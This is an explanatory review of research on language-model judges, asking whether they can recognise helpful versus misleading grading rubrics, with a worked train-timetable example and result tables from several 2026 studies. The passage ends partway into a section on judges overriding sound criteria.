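# Whether language-model judges can tell when a rubric helps or misleads them

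## How judges use rubrics, and what it means for a rubric to help

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades what other models write. It reads a prompt and either scores one answer or picks the better of two. Developers use these judges for open-ended work like essays, advice and research reports, where no program can check the answer and human graders are slow and expensive. A judge acts as a reward model when its verdicts are used to train another model or to pick the best of that model's drafts. A model trained this way learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly prefers.

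Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a gold label, which marks the answer the experiment treats as better. The gold label often comes from human annotators, but it can also record a fact, such as which of two programs runs. A judge that guesses at random gets about half the pairs right.

Many judges also receive a rubric, a written set of criteria for the task. The idea comes from educational testing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organised, separable from one another, and open to independent checking. With an analytic rubric, the judge rates several dimensions of an answer on a scale. Atomic rubrics, often written as checklists, reduce each criterion to a yes/no question.

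### One judgment, step by step

Suppose a user writes: "My flight leaves at 14:20 and check-in closes 45 minutes before that. Trains leave on the hour and the half hour and take 50 minutes. What is the latest train I can take?" Check-in closes at 13:35, so the train must leave by 12:45, and the latest one that does is the 12:30.

Answer A is two sentences long and recommends the 12:30 train, which arrives fifteen minutes before check-in closes. Answer B is four paragraphs long, with headings, packing tips and a note on security queues. It recommends the 13:00, which arrives half an hour before the flight leaves but fifteen minutes after check-in closes. The gold label is A.

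In a rubric-free judgment, the judge reads the prompt and both answers, writes out some reasoning, and then gives the letter of the answer it prefers. Suppose it prefers A, but only slightly, because B looks so thorough.

A helpful rubric for the same judge could have three criteria: the answer counts back from the close of check-in, the train it names arrives before then, and no later train does. The judge takes the criteria one by one, looks for the relevant passage in each answer, and records that A meets all three and B meets none. A misleading rubric might instead require the answer to explain its advice in detail, cover related matters such as luggage, and name a specific train. B now meets all three criteria and A meets one. These criteria would all be fair for a travel guide, but here they reward length.

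The yeses and noes still have to become a verdict. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, write the strict version as a weighted sum:

f(P, R) = w₁g₁(P, R) + … + wₘgₘ(P, R)

P is the prompt and R is the answer. Each g is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not, each w is a weight of zero or more, and the answer with the larger sum wins. With equal weights, A wins 3–0 under the first rubric and loses 1–3 under the second. A judge using this formula can misread a single criterion, but it cannot reject the rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) instead puts the rubric in the judge's prompt as text, and the judge reasons before choosing a letter and can use the criteria or ignore them. A judge's ability to tell a good rubric from a bad one matters only if it has that freedom, or if there is a separate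 step to accept or reject the rubric before the sum.

The way a judge checks criteria also affects the outcome. *RubricEval* (2026) compares judges that check the whole list in one pass with judges that make a separate call for each criterion, and finds the separate calls more reliable but more expensive. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria on the list, even when the answer stays the same. This may partly explain the difference in reliability, and it suggests that a faulty criterion could also distort the verdicts on other criteria.

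### Where rubrics come from

Experts write some rubrics. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues, or nearly ten per dialogue. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently drafted yes/no criteria for each of 1,147 preference pairs. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping only what both supported, and a final pass looked for contradictions and overlaps. Few projects can afford such careful checking for every prompt, and Chen and colleagues name the expense as the direct motive for automation.

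One cheaper approach is to have a strong model write the rubric and weaker models apply it. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had a frontier model read Taiwanese examination papers once and extract the official answers and marking criteria, which low-cost models then used for the repeated grading. A self-generated rubric has no such official source. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a baseline in which the judge first sees only the prompt, sketches what a strong answer would need, lists likely failures and writes four to seven criteria. A second call then scores the two answers against those criteria. Neither step uses labels or outside examples, so a judge that misunderstands the prompt can write its mistake into the criteria and then score the answers by them. In the train example, a judge that counts back from departure would write "Does the train arrive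 before 14:20?" and pass the wrong answer.

Rubric writers also differ in whether they see the answers. Zhang and colleagues' annotators wrote rubrics without seeing them, so that nobody could tailor a criterion to a favourite. The rubric generator in *C2* sees both answers, and each rubric it writes opens with an analysis that sometimes includes a verdict on which answer is better. In a printed example about home-made bubble solution, this verdict comes before the first criterion. A judge that reads such a rubric receives the generator's verdict along with the criteria.

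Hardly anyone checks these rubrics before use. A proper check would compare the judge's verdicts with and without the rubric against gold labels, but a rubric written for one prompt may be used for only a few judgments, and where gold labels exist there is little need for the judge. Kawabata and Sugawara observe that current methods largely assume the rubric is correct. The last chance to catch an error therefore comes when the judge applies the rubric.

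### Rubric utility

Whether a rubric helps is a question about its effect. A judge that must end on A or B assigns a probability to each letter, so an experimenter can measure how far a rubric moves the probability of the correct one. Kawabata and Sugawara define the shift as

Δ = p(gold | case, rubric) − p(gold | case)

The case is the prompt together with its two answers. This Δ is the rubric's utility for that judge on that case. A helpful rubric has a positive value and a misleading one a negative value. With invented probabilities, the train example might look like this:

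| Rubric | Criteria met by A | Criteria met by B | Probability of A | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.60 | – |
| Counts back from check-in | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Rewards length | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| Vague ("Is it clear? Is it polite?") | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.61 | +0.01 |

The usual measure over many cases is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Utility is accuracy with rubrics minus accuracy without them, which equals the number of verdicts the rubrics corrected minus the number they made wrong, divided by the number of cases. Since each prompt tends to have its own rubric, utility describes a way of producing rubrics more than any single rubric. If rubrics correct 12 verdicts in 100 and make 10 wrong, accuracy rises by only two points, although 22 verdicts changed. Utility can also be negative, as Shen and colleagues found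 when they measured rubrics that left judges less accurate than no rubric.

The two measures can give different results for a single case. A move from 0.60 to 0.90 doesn't change the verdict, but a much smaller move from 0.52 to 0.48 turns a right answer into a wrong one.

### The same rubric, different judges

A rubric's utility depends on which judge uses it. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a fixed model plus a rubric as a new judge, "induced by" the rubric, and holds that this combined judge is what should be audited. The possible range of Δ also depends on the judge. A judge that already gives the gold label a probability of 0.98 can gain at most 0.02 from any rubric but can lose as much as 0.98.

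Kawabata and Sugawara gave rubrics written by Qwen3-32B to two smaller judges that they had trained to reason before answering. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 70.4% for the judge built on Tulu3-8B and from 74.7% to 78.4% for the stronger one built on Qwen3-8B. Some of the weaker judge's gain may have come from rubrics that passed on Qwen3-32B's own opinion of the answers, since it could see both when it wrote them.

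The human rubrics of Zhang and colleagues avoid that problem. They raised DeepSeek-v3.2 from 38.8% to 84.9%, Gemini-3-Pro from 57.3% to 82.5%, and GPT-4o-mini from 40.2% to 73.4%. DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini started less than two points apart but finished more than eleven apart, so room for improvement doesn't fully explain the gains; a judge also has to apply the criteria well. The gains are probably larger than they would be in everyday use, because the benchmark favours pairs in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident, which pushes some rubric-free judges below chance.

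A rubric's effect also depends on what else the judge is given. On twelve of his exam questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer. Reliability, meaning the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers and not between judges, went from 0.880 to 0.888, which is no real change. When he removed the official answer too, it fell to 0.628. The criteria were sound, but they added no measurable reliability when the judge already had the official answer. Lin had no human grades for comparison, so these figures describe consistency more directly than accuracy.

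### Quality is not utility

Rubric quality is how clear, relevant and complete a rubric looks on inspection. It ought to predict utility, and may often do so, but a rubric can have either one without the other. Lin's criteria had quality but no measurable utility. The same is true of any rubric that both answers fully satisfy. Zhang and colleagues report such a case about drinking enough water, where the judge broke the tie with a consideration that wasn't in the criteria.

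A rubric can also look sensible but mislead the judge. One user in the same benchmark asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. Using a model-written rubric that checked whether the calculation was valid, the judge preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked for the missing rate. The human label favored the answer that asked. A poor rubric can also help by luck. "Is the answer under fifty words?" is a poor criterion for travel advice, yet in the train example it picks A.

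Clarifying or expanding a rubric does not guarantee that it will help either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels increased judges' agreement with one another but not with people. *SoK* (2026), a review of the grading of legal answers, cites work in which model-written elaborations of human rubrics lowered agreement. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that rubrics for legal work recovered a known quality ranking less well than direct comparison did, but suggests that they may still be useful for analysis.

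Researchers do not always distinguish a rubric's quality from its utility. Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 grade rubrics for quality from 1 to 5, separately from measuring Δ. But GPT-5 saw both answers, and the lowest grade was for rubrics that would lead an evaluator to the wrong judgment, so the grade was already a prediction of utility.

### When a judge could notice, and how it can go wrong

A judge could assess a rubric from the prompt and the rubric alone, before it sees any answer. A close reading can reveal some flaws at this stage. For example, one rubric in *C2* had a criterion about whether code preserved commas inside words, although commas separated the words in that programming task. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rubric text also carries some information about how judges will decide. A probe, which is a predictor, forecast judges' outputs from the rubric at better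 than chance without seeing the answers. But judges' outputs may differ from the correct ones. A judge also cannot tell from the rubric text whether both answers will pass every criterion.

A judge that also sees the answers can work out which one the rubric favours and whether the criteria address the difference that matters. Kawabata and Sugawara trained a judge to make its assessment at this stage, labelling the rubric helpful or misleading just before it gives its verdict. This risks circularity, because a judge that already favours the longer answer may find fault with any rubric that counts against that answer, and the assessment then only repeats the judge's initial preference.

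The judge could also decide once without the rubric and once with it, then reconsider if the verdict changes. This requires at least one extra judgment, and a change shows that the rubric affected the verdict, but not which verdict was right.

The assessment can fail in two ways, wherever it happens. False acceptance means following a misleading rubric, as when the judge in the train example counts paragraphs and chooses an answer that would send the traveller to a closed check-in desk. False rejection means discarding a helpful rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara give an example in which a user in Scotland asked whether it was cheaper to heat one room with electricity or the whole house with gas. The rubric asked for a comparison of the costs and efficiencies of both. The judge rejected it, partly for ignoring energy efficiency, which the rubric mentioned, and chose a one-sentence answer with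 no figures.

A judge can override a good criterion without calling it bad. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that answer B failed to supply one, then picked B for its better explanation. A judge can also assess a rubric correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. One judge in *C2* accepted a sound rubric but mixed up the answers and chose the wrong letter. Counting wrong verdicts alone could not distinguish this error from wrongly accepting a bad rubric.

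## Accuracy with and without a rubric

Before they trained a judge to reject bad rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara ran two experiments on their judges built on Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, each trained on 5,000 preference pairs without rubrics. Both experiments used the hard subset of RM-Bench, where the worse answer in each pair is the more polished one, so a judge that rewards style will often choose wrongly.

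### When judges write their own rubrics

In the first experiment, each judge's base model read the prompt and both answers and wrote one rubric per case, with a short analysis followed by a list of yes/no questions. The trained judge then decided the case with and without the rubric. Δ is the change in the probability of the gold label.

Most changes were close to zero. When a rubric did move the Tulu3 judge, it was much more often away from the right answer than towards it. The Qwen3 judge's changes were more balanced, but few rubrics clearly helped either judge.

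A change near zero could mean that the judge ignored the rubric or that the rubric contained nothing useful, and many rubrics contained very little that was useful. Kawabata and Sugawara read 80 rubrics by the untrained Qwen3-8B, without knowing which of two models had written each one. They found that 27 relied on abstract questions such as "Is it accurate?", 21 had irrelevant criteria, and 17 left out something important in the prompt. Some had more than one of these faults, and only 28 had none.

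Across four full benchmarks, self-generated rubrics lowered the Tulu3 judge's average accuracy from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised the Qwen3 judge's from 74.7% to 75.6%. Accuracy varied by about half a point between repeated training runs, so Tulu3's loss is probably real, but Qwen3's gain is less certain.

### Good and bad rubrics for the same case

The second experiment tested whether better rubrics would have made a difference. The base model wrote five rubrics for each case, and GPT-5 rated each one from 1 to 5. Kawabata and Sugawara kept the 300 cases that had at least one rubric rated 4 or 5 and at least one rated 1 or 2. Every case therefore appeared in every condition, so differences in difficulty between cases cannot explain the results.

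| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Picked at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The judges clearly did respond to rubrics. A low-rated rubric lowered each judge's accuracy by about eleven points, while a high-rated one raised it by eight points for Tulu3, the weaker judge, and almost fourteen for Qwen3, the stronger. If these were the only two kinds of rubric, about 57% of Tulu3's rubrics and 46% of Qwen3's would have to be high-rated for the judges to match their accuracy without rubrics. In a separate sample of 200 cases, GPT-5 gave Tulu3-8B's rubrics a mean rating of 2.11 and Qwen3-8B's a mean of 3.15, which is consistent with Tulu3's small overall loss and Qwen3's small overall gain.

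How much the ratings prove depends on what information GPT-5 had. It was given both answers, but the prompt that Kawabata and Sugawara print has no place for the gold label. GPT-5 had to judge which answer was better, so its ratings don't simply repeat the label.

But they are not evidence that a model can predict a rubric's effect from its text either. GPT-5 is a much stronger judge than the two 8B models, and it could pick the better answer first and then mark down any rubric that favoured the other one. A developer with access to GPT-5 could just use it to judge the answers.

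A further complication is that the opening analyses in some rubrics include a verdict on which answer is better. In one printed example, about a cubic equation whose roots are three different positive integers, Tulu3-8B correctly chose answer A in its analysis. But the rubric's criteria were generic questions about whether the steps were complete and the solution correct, and GPT-5 rated the rubric 2. So a low-rated rubric can still give the judge the right verdict, and a high-rated one may help partly through its analysis. The experiment does not separate the effect of the criteria from that of the analysis.

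### Human rubrics against the judge's own

Zhang and colleagues tested seven judges on the same 1,147 pairs with no rubric, with a rubric the judge generated itself, and with one that people wrote.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Gain from own rubric | Human rubric | Further gain from human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 3.1 | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 2.4 | 84.2% | 24.9 |
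| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 1.6 | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 4.4 | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 3.1 | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 6.5 | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 19.0 | 84.9% | 27.1 |

All seven judges were more accurate with their own rubrics than with none, but the gains were only 1.6 to 6.5 points for every judge except DeepSeek-v3.2. Some of the gain may come from extra reasoning rather than from the rubrics themselves, because judges with a rubric worked through the criteria before giving a verdict, while judges without one gave a verdict with no explicit reasoning.

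The gap between self-generated and human rubrics does not have this problem, because the judge checks criteria in both conditions. It is also surprisingly consistent across judges. They all gained 22 to 28 points when a human rubric replaced their own, even though they differed by almost 19 points without a rubric.

The people who wrote the human rubrics, like the models, did not see the answers, but they chose better criteria. Zhang and colleagues compared five rubric-writing methods with the human rubrics. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched nothing in the human rubric. An unmatched criterion can distract the judge from the one that decides the case, even if it is correct.

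One prompt asked for Java code that could translate every SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a database that doesn't use SQL. The human rubric required the answer to say that this was unrealistic and specify which queries it covered. The model-written rubric required particular libraries and was written as if full coverage were possible. With that rubric, the judge preferred code that claimed to handle every query over an answer that stated its limits.

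More computation did not help the models find the missing criteria. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled four rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32, and its score fell from 46.7% to 45.7% with repeated revision. But it scored 64.5% with only two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 72.7% with eight.

### Rubrics that models write from the prompt alone

Rubrics that models write without seeing the answers can make judges much less accurate. *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on two benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the judge picks the best of four answers, so guessing gets 25% right. On the older RewardBench, it picks the better of two. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, averaged over three runs.

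| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Rubric by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.80% | 46.10% | 54.44% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.04% | 50.63% | 57.01% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 67.58% | 60.58% | 62.54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.27% | 68.69% | – |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 77.24% | 75.80% | 74.83% |

On RewardBench, all five judges lost accuracy when they used their own rubrics, by between 1.4 and 6.2 points. On the other benchmark, only DeepSeek-V4-Flash avoided a loss, and it gained less than half a point. Special training did not remove the problem. Rubric-ARM-8B pairs a model trained to write rubrics with one trained to judge with them, and the judge scored higher on both benchmarks without the other model's rubrics.

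These results seem to conflict with those of Kawabata and Sugawara, whose Qwen3-8B judge improved from 67.6% to 69.4% on RewardBench 2 with self-generated rubrics. Their rubric writer was given the answers, unlike Yue and colleagues', which could explain the difference because it could write criteria about the point on which the answers differed. But Kawabata and Sugawara's judge was also trained to reason about preferences, and the prompts were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

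Yue and colleagues blame the missing information. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to classify 200 wrong judgments from each of five domains, all made by Qwen3-8B with its own rubrics. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of the classifications, and criteria that were misaligned or too rigid accounted for another 24.1%. But these figures don't show that the rubrics caused the errors. Qwen3-8B gets 43% of the cases wrong without any rubric, so many of the sampled errors would probably have happened anyway.

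Yue and colleagues tried many versions of the prompt, including one that told the judge to treat the rubric as "merely an AI-generated reference", but none was enough to stop the rubrics from misleading it. They give no accuracy figure for this result, so the warning may have reduced the harm a little. The result is still direct evidence on whether judges can tell good rubrics from bad, because the warning allowed the judge to disregard a rubric but left it to recognise when to do so.

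### Rubrics that supply missing information

Rubrics help most when they contain information the judge would otherwise have to work out, and the clearest example is an official answer. In Lin's exam study, judges agreed with one another just as much when he removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, and much less when he removed both.

One of Lin's controls comes close to a test of accuracy. He included an answer sheet made up of the official answers, which should earn nearly full marks. It averaged 0.990 of the available marks in the main study, but 0.957 when the judges had neither the criteria nor the official answers. Scores in general rose by 0.074 of full marks in that condition, so the judges became more lenient overall but marked down some correct answers.

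Without the official answer, the judges still separated good answers from bad on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves, but on questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores shrank to about a third. Essay scores barely varied under any condition, even with a rubric that defined 26 levels of performance. The six models may have written equally good essays, or the judges may have been unable to tell better essays from worse ones, and only human markers could settle which. Lin's result is therefore good evidence for rubrics that are backed by an official answer, but much weaker evidence about rubrics for open-ended writing.

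Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, found that model-written rubrics clearly improved accuracy on a more open task. They work on Tencent's search engine, Yuanbao Search, which gathers web documents for a language model to use in its answers. Their judge compares two sets of documents and decides which would be more useful for a query. On 2,000 such pairs, it agreed with people 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one, a net gain of 212 verdicts.

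Much more work goes into these rubrics than into the self-generated ones above:

1. ChatGPT, Claude and GLM each answer the query using live web searches.
2. A model extracts criteria from the three answers and merges them into broad headings, such as "Performance" for a query about a tablet computer.
3. A model reads the 15 documents that the search engine ranks highest and replaces the headings with specific facts to look for. It also adds faults that lose points.
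4. A check against search results removes criteria with wrong figures, names or dates.

Lu and colleagues then left out one part at a time. Agreement fell to 72.8% without the criteria for faults and to 74.3% without the specific facts from the documents. It was 77.7% with one model instead of three, and almost unchanged, at 79.0%, when all criteria had equal weight. The version without the documents still beat the rubric-free judge by 5.6 points, so a model can write a useful rubric without seeing the candidates if it has researched the question first.

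The comparison with Yue and colleagues is unusually close, because both studies used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge. In Yue and colleagues' study, the model gained almost nothing from rubrics it wrote from the prompt alone. But the tasks are very different, and a checklist may be more useful for choosing between sets of documents, as Lu and colleagues' judge does, than between finished answers. Tencent's developers also evaluated their own system. In another part of the project, human annotators used the rubrics when labelling documents. If the people who judged the 2,000 pairs also used them, they agreed with the judge partly because both followed the same rubrics.

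Labelled examples can also supply guidance that a rubric lacks. Yue and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash study a judge's attempts at 100 labelled cases from one domain and write a general guide to judging that domain, as an alternative to a new rubric for every prompt. They drafted several guides and kept the one that gave the best accuracy on those cases. On the remaining cases of RewardBench 2, the guides raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.04% to 70.48% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.27% to 86.78%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the guides it used, so its improvement cannot be explained by help from a stronger model. The judges could evidently follow written advice, and the advice was better when it was based on labelled cases.

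Even this advice helped only in the domain it came from. A guide from RewardBench 2's Focus domain lowered accuracy by about a fifth when the judge used it on factual questions.

### How strong the judge is

A weak judge gains more from a stronger model's rubric than a strong judge does. In Kawabata and Sugawara's tests of two judges, the difference in gains was largest on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct reasoning and facts. The Tulu3 judge scored 35.8% without a rubric, 35.2% with its own and 59.2% with rubrics written by Qwen3-32B, which was given both answers. Qwen3-32B's rubrics raised the Qwen3-8B judge's score only from 60.1% to 63.9%.

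When the stronger author writes rubrics from the prompt alone, most of the benefit disappears. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B's own rubrics lowered its accuracy, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rubrics left it about where it was without a rubric. Those rubrics also lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy by 2.4 points. Without a rubric, that judge was already nine points more accurate than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so it was following a weaker model's criteria.

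A judge that is accurate without a rubric can still lose accuracy when it uses rubrics it wrote itself. In thinking mode, Qwen3-8B was almost as accurate as DeepSeek-V4-Flash without a rubric, but with its own rubrics it lost seven points on RewardBench 2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost none. Reasoning better about answers may not help a model write better criteria.

A judge must also be able to apply a good criterion. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) shows how often judges miss a fault. It takes the record of an AI agent researching a question and inserts a single fault into the agent's reasoning, tool use or final report. The judge scores the original and altered versions separately, and succeeds only if it gives the original a higher score. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that notices no faults can have an accuracy of zero.

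Qwen3-8B succeeded on 0.7% of the reasoning faults, 3.8% of the tool-use faults and 14.5% of the report faults. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 26.4%, 54.5% and 47.5%, and none of the 14 judges reached 55% in any group. When judges use a rubric in this benchmark, their score is the average of their marks on its criteria, so a criterion about evidence can help only if the judge gives the two versions different marks for evidence. The accuracies suggest a limit on what a rubric can do for a weak judge, but they do not measure how much a rubric adds, because they only show how judges differ from one another.

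A complete enough rubric can make a judge's strength matter much less. With the full rubric, Lin's judges gave almost the same average scores at low and high reasoning effort, and frontier models graded no more consistently than cheaper ones. When he removed the criteria and the official answers, the judges had to work out the answer themselves in order to grade. Every judge's scores then moved further from the consensus the panel had reached with the full rubric, but the scores of judges using more reasoning moved less.

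### What an average over rubrics hides

A small average change can combine large gains with large losses. The table breaks down two of Yue and colleagues' results on RewardBench 2, both using rubrics the judge wrote itself.

| Domain | Qwen3-8B, no rubric | Qwen3-8B, own rubric | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no rubric | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.18% | 45.28% | 69.07% | 64.98% |
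| Focus | 74.35% | 73.97% | 88.61% | 87.43% |
| Mathematics | 59.04% | 58.07% | 70.68% | 73.49% |
| Precise instruction following | 30.00% | 34.67% | 45.00% | 56.67% |
| Safety | 69.62% | 41.14% | 68.00% | 60.86% |
| Average | 57.04% | 50.63% | 68.27% | 68.69% |

A rubric barely changes DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average accuracy, but it raises accuracy on precise instruction following by almost twelve points and lowers it on safety by seven. For Qwen3-8B, safety accounts for nearly nine tenths of the drop in average accuracy. Its rubrics helped with precise instruction following, where the prompt states the requirements and a rubric only has to list them.

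Zhang and colleagues also found a large average gain that did not extend to every category. DeepSeek-v3.2's own rubrics raised its overall accuracy by 19 points, with gains of 35 points on chat and 31 on instruction following. Its accuracy stayed level on science and mathematics and fell from 33.8% to 31.3% on safety. Human rubrics raised safety accuracy to 95.0%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to explicit rules about when to refuse. Models often fail to propose such rules. A model that writes criteria for a dangerous request may list what a complete answer should contain, and a refusal would fail those criteria.

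The domain figures are averages too, and Lu and colleagues' gain of 212 verdicts is a net figure, which could include verdicts that the rubrics changed from right to wrong. Recognising misleading rubrics could improve accuracy considerably if there were 200 such verdicts, but not at all if there were none.

In Yue and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 68.7% accuracy when it always used its rubrics and 68.3% when it never did. Using them only for mathematics and precise instruction following would have raised the average to 71.2%, which gives a rough idea of how much even a crude choice could help. However, choosing those two categories required the gold labels, which a judge does not have when it decides whether to follow a rubric.

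## What judges do when the criteria are wrong or incomplete

Low-rated rubrics lowered accuracy by about eleven points in Kawabata and Sugawara's experiment, and a warning in the prompt did not stop bad rubrics from misleading Yue and colleagues' judges. Both results suggest that judges follow whatever criteria they receive. But the rubrics in those experiments differed in many ways at once, and some of Kawabata and Sugawara's included a verdict on the answers. A more direct test changes one criterion, keeps the answer the same, and checks whether the verdict changes. Judges often keep the same verdict in these tests, which suggests that they don't always follow the criteria they are given.

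### Reversed criteria

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a test of reversed criteria on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Mistral-7B, a small language model, rewrote a criterion for each conversation to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The judge then decided whether the same answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one.

The verdict flipped in 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answers and in 32.2% when LLaMA had written them. Both models only wrote answers, although they are sometimes described as judges in the paper's appendix. The only judge named in the paper's set-up is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model.

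| Verdicts on the original and reversed criteria | Gemma's answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| One "met", one "not met" | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
| "Met" both times | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| "Not met" both times | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

When reversing a criterion didn't change the verdict, the judge had almost always rejected the answer under both versions, and some of these double rejections may have been correct. For example, an answer that never mentions side effects fails both "States that iron tablets can cause nausea" and the reversed criterion "States that iron tablets do not cause nausea". The verdict has to change only if the reversed criterion is a strict negation, such as "Does not state that iron tablets can cause nausea". A check that the meaning was reversed could accept either kind of reversal, so the low flip rates may overstate how often the judge ignored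 the change.

A companion test largely avoids this problem by keeping the criterion and changing the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and another meant to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both verdicts right in 37.7% of cases, got both wrong in 17.8%, and gave the two answers the same verdict in the rest. About 60% of its individual verdicts were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Some answers may not have done what Mistral-7B intended, but this judge probably applies even sound criteria poorly. Its failure to respond to reversed criteria is therefore weak evidence that it was applying a better standard of its own.

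### Wrong reference answers

A reference answer also acts as a criterion, because the judge has to check whether an answer matches it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges false reference answers to factual questions. Each question had two references, the original and a false one, and two candidate answers, one matching each reference. The judge saw one reference and one candidate at a time. The gold label was "correct" whenever the two matched, even if both were false.

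Some of the false references were absurd and others were plausible. The original answer to one question about goalkeepers was Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaced him with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, while a plausible swap, written by GPT-5, replaced him with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The table shows accuracy on SciQ, the set of science questions where most judges lost the most accuracy. Each kind of swap has its own baseline, because accuracy with the original reference also depends on how often the judge rejects the candidate that matches the false reference.

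| Judge | Original reference | Random swap | Original reference | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking mode | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every candidate would score 50% here. One that ignored the false reference and graded by the truth would score zero, because it would reject the candidate that matched the reference and accept the one that didn't. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 35.1%, so it must have accepted the true answer, against its instructions, in at least 30% of cases. Lee and colleagues report that the most common problem was rejecting candidates that plainly matched the false reference.

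Judges are less accurate when given a false reference, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the judges' own knowledge. Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, judges lost more accuracy when the false reference named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it named an obscure one. In the second, the researchers took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced the correct reference with the judge's own wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy hardly changed.

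In the second test, the judges followed the original references, which contradicted their answers, as reliably as they followed references that agreed with them. Lee and colleagues conclude from this test that judges follow a reference reliably when it agrees with what they believe, but the result shows that disagreement alone doesn't make a judge override a reference. The judge's confidence may matter instead, since a judge is often unsure about the questions it gets wrong. If so, these judges were using references selectively, in a crude way, by deferring to them when their own answers were least reliable.

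This selectivity gives little protection in practice, because judges overrode absurd references far more often than plausible ones, and errors in a real answer key are more likely to be plausible. On the two datasets where plausible swaps did the least damage, the seven judges with detailed results still scored between 87.0% and 99.7%, so they nearly always marked by the false answer. Lee and colleagues had kept only false references that all 13 judges had identified as incorrect, so the judges were following answers they could recognise as wrong.

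Larger models were not consistently more faithful to the reference. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, lost more accuracy than the 7B version. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, adding worked examples and giving more detailed instructions did not solve the problem either. But models trained to reason did much better. Under random swaps on SciQ, Qwen-3-30B lost 14 points in thinking mode, compared with 49 without it. GPT-5 lost at most three points on each of the four datasets, so Lee and colleagues' claim that all judges lose substantial accuracy is too strong.

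### When judges override sound criteria

Judges also depart from sound criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 judges on 2,458 cases. Each case paired one criterion with either a long research report or the record of an AI agent working on software. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were ambiguous or impossible to verify, and people then labelled whether each output met its criterion.

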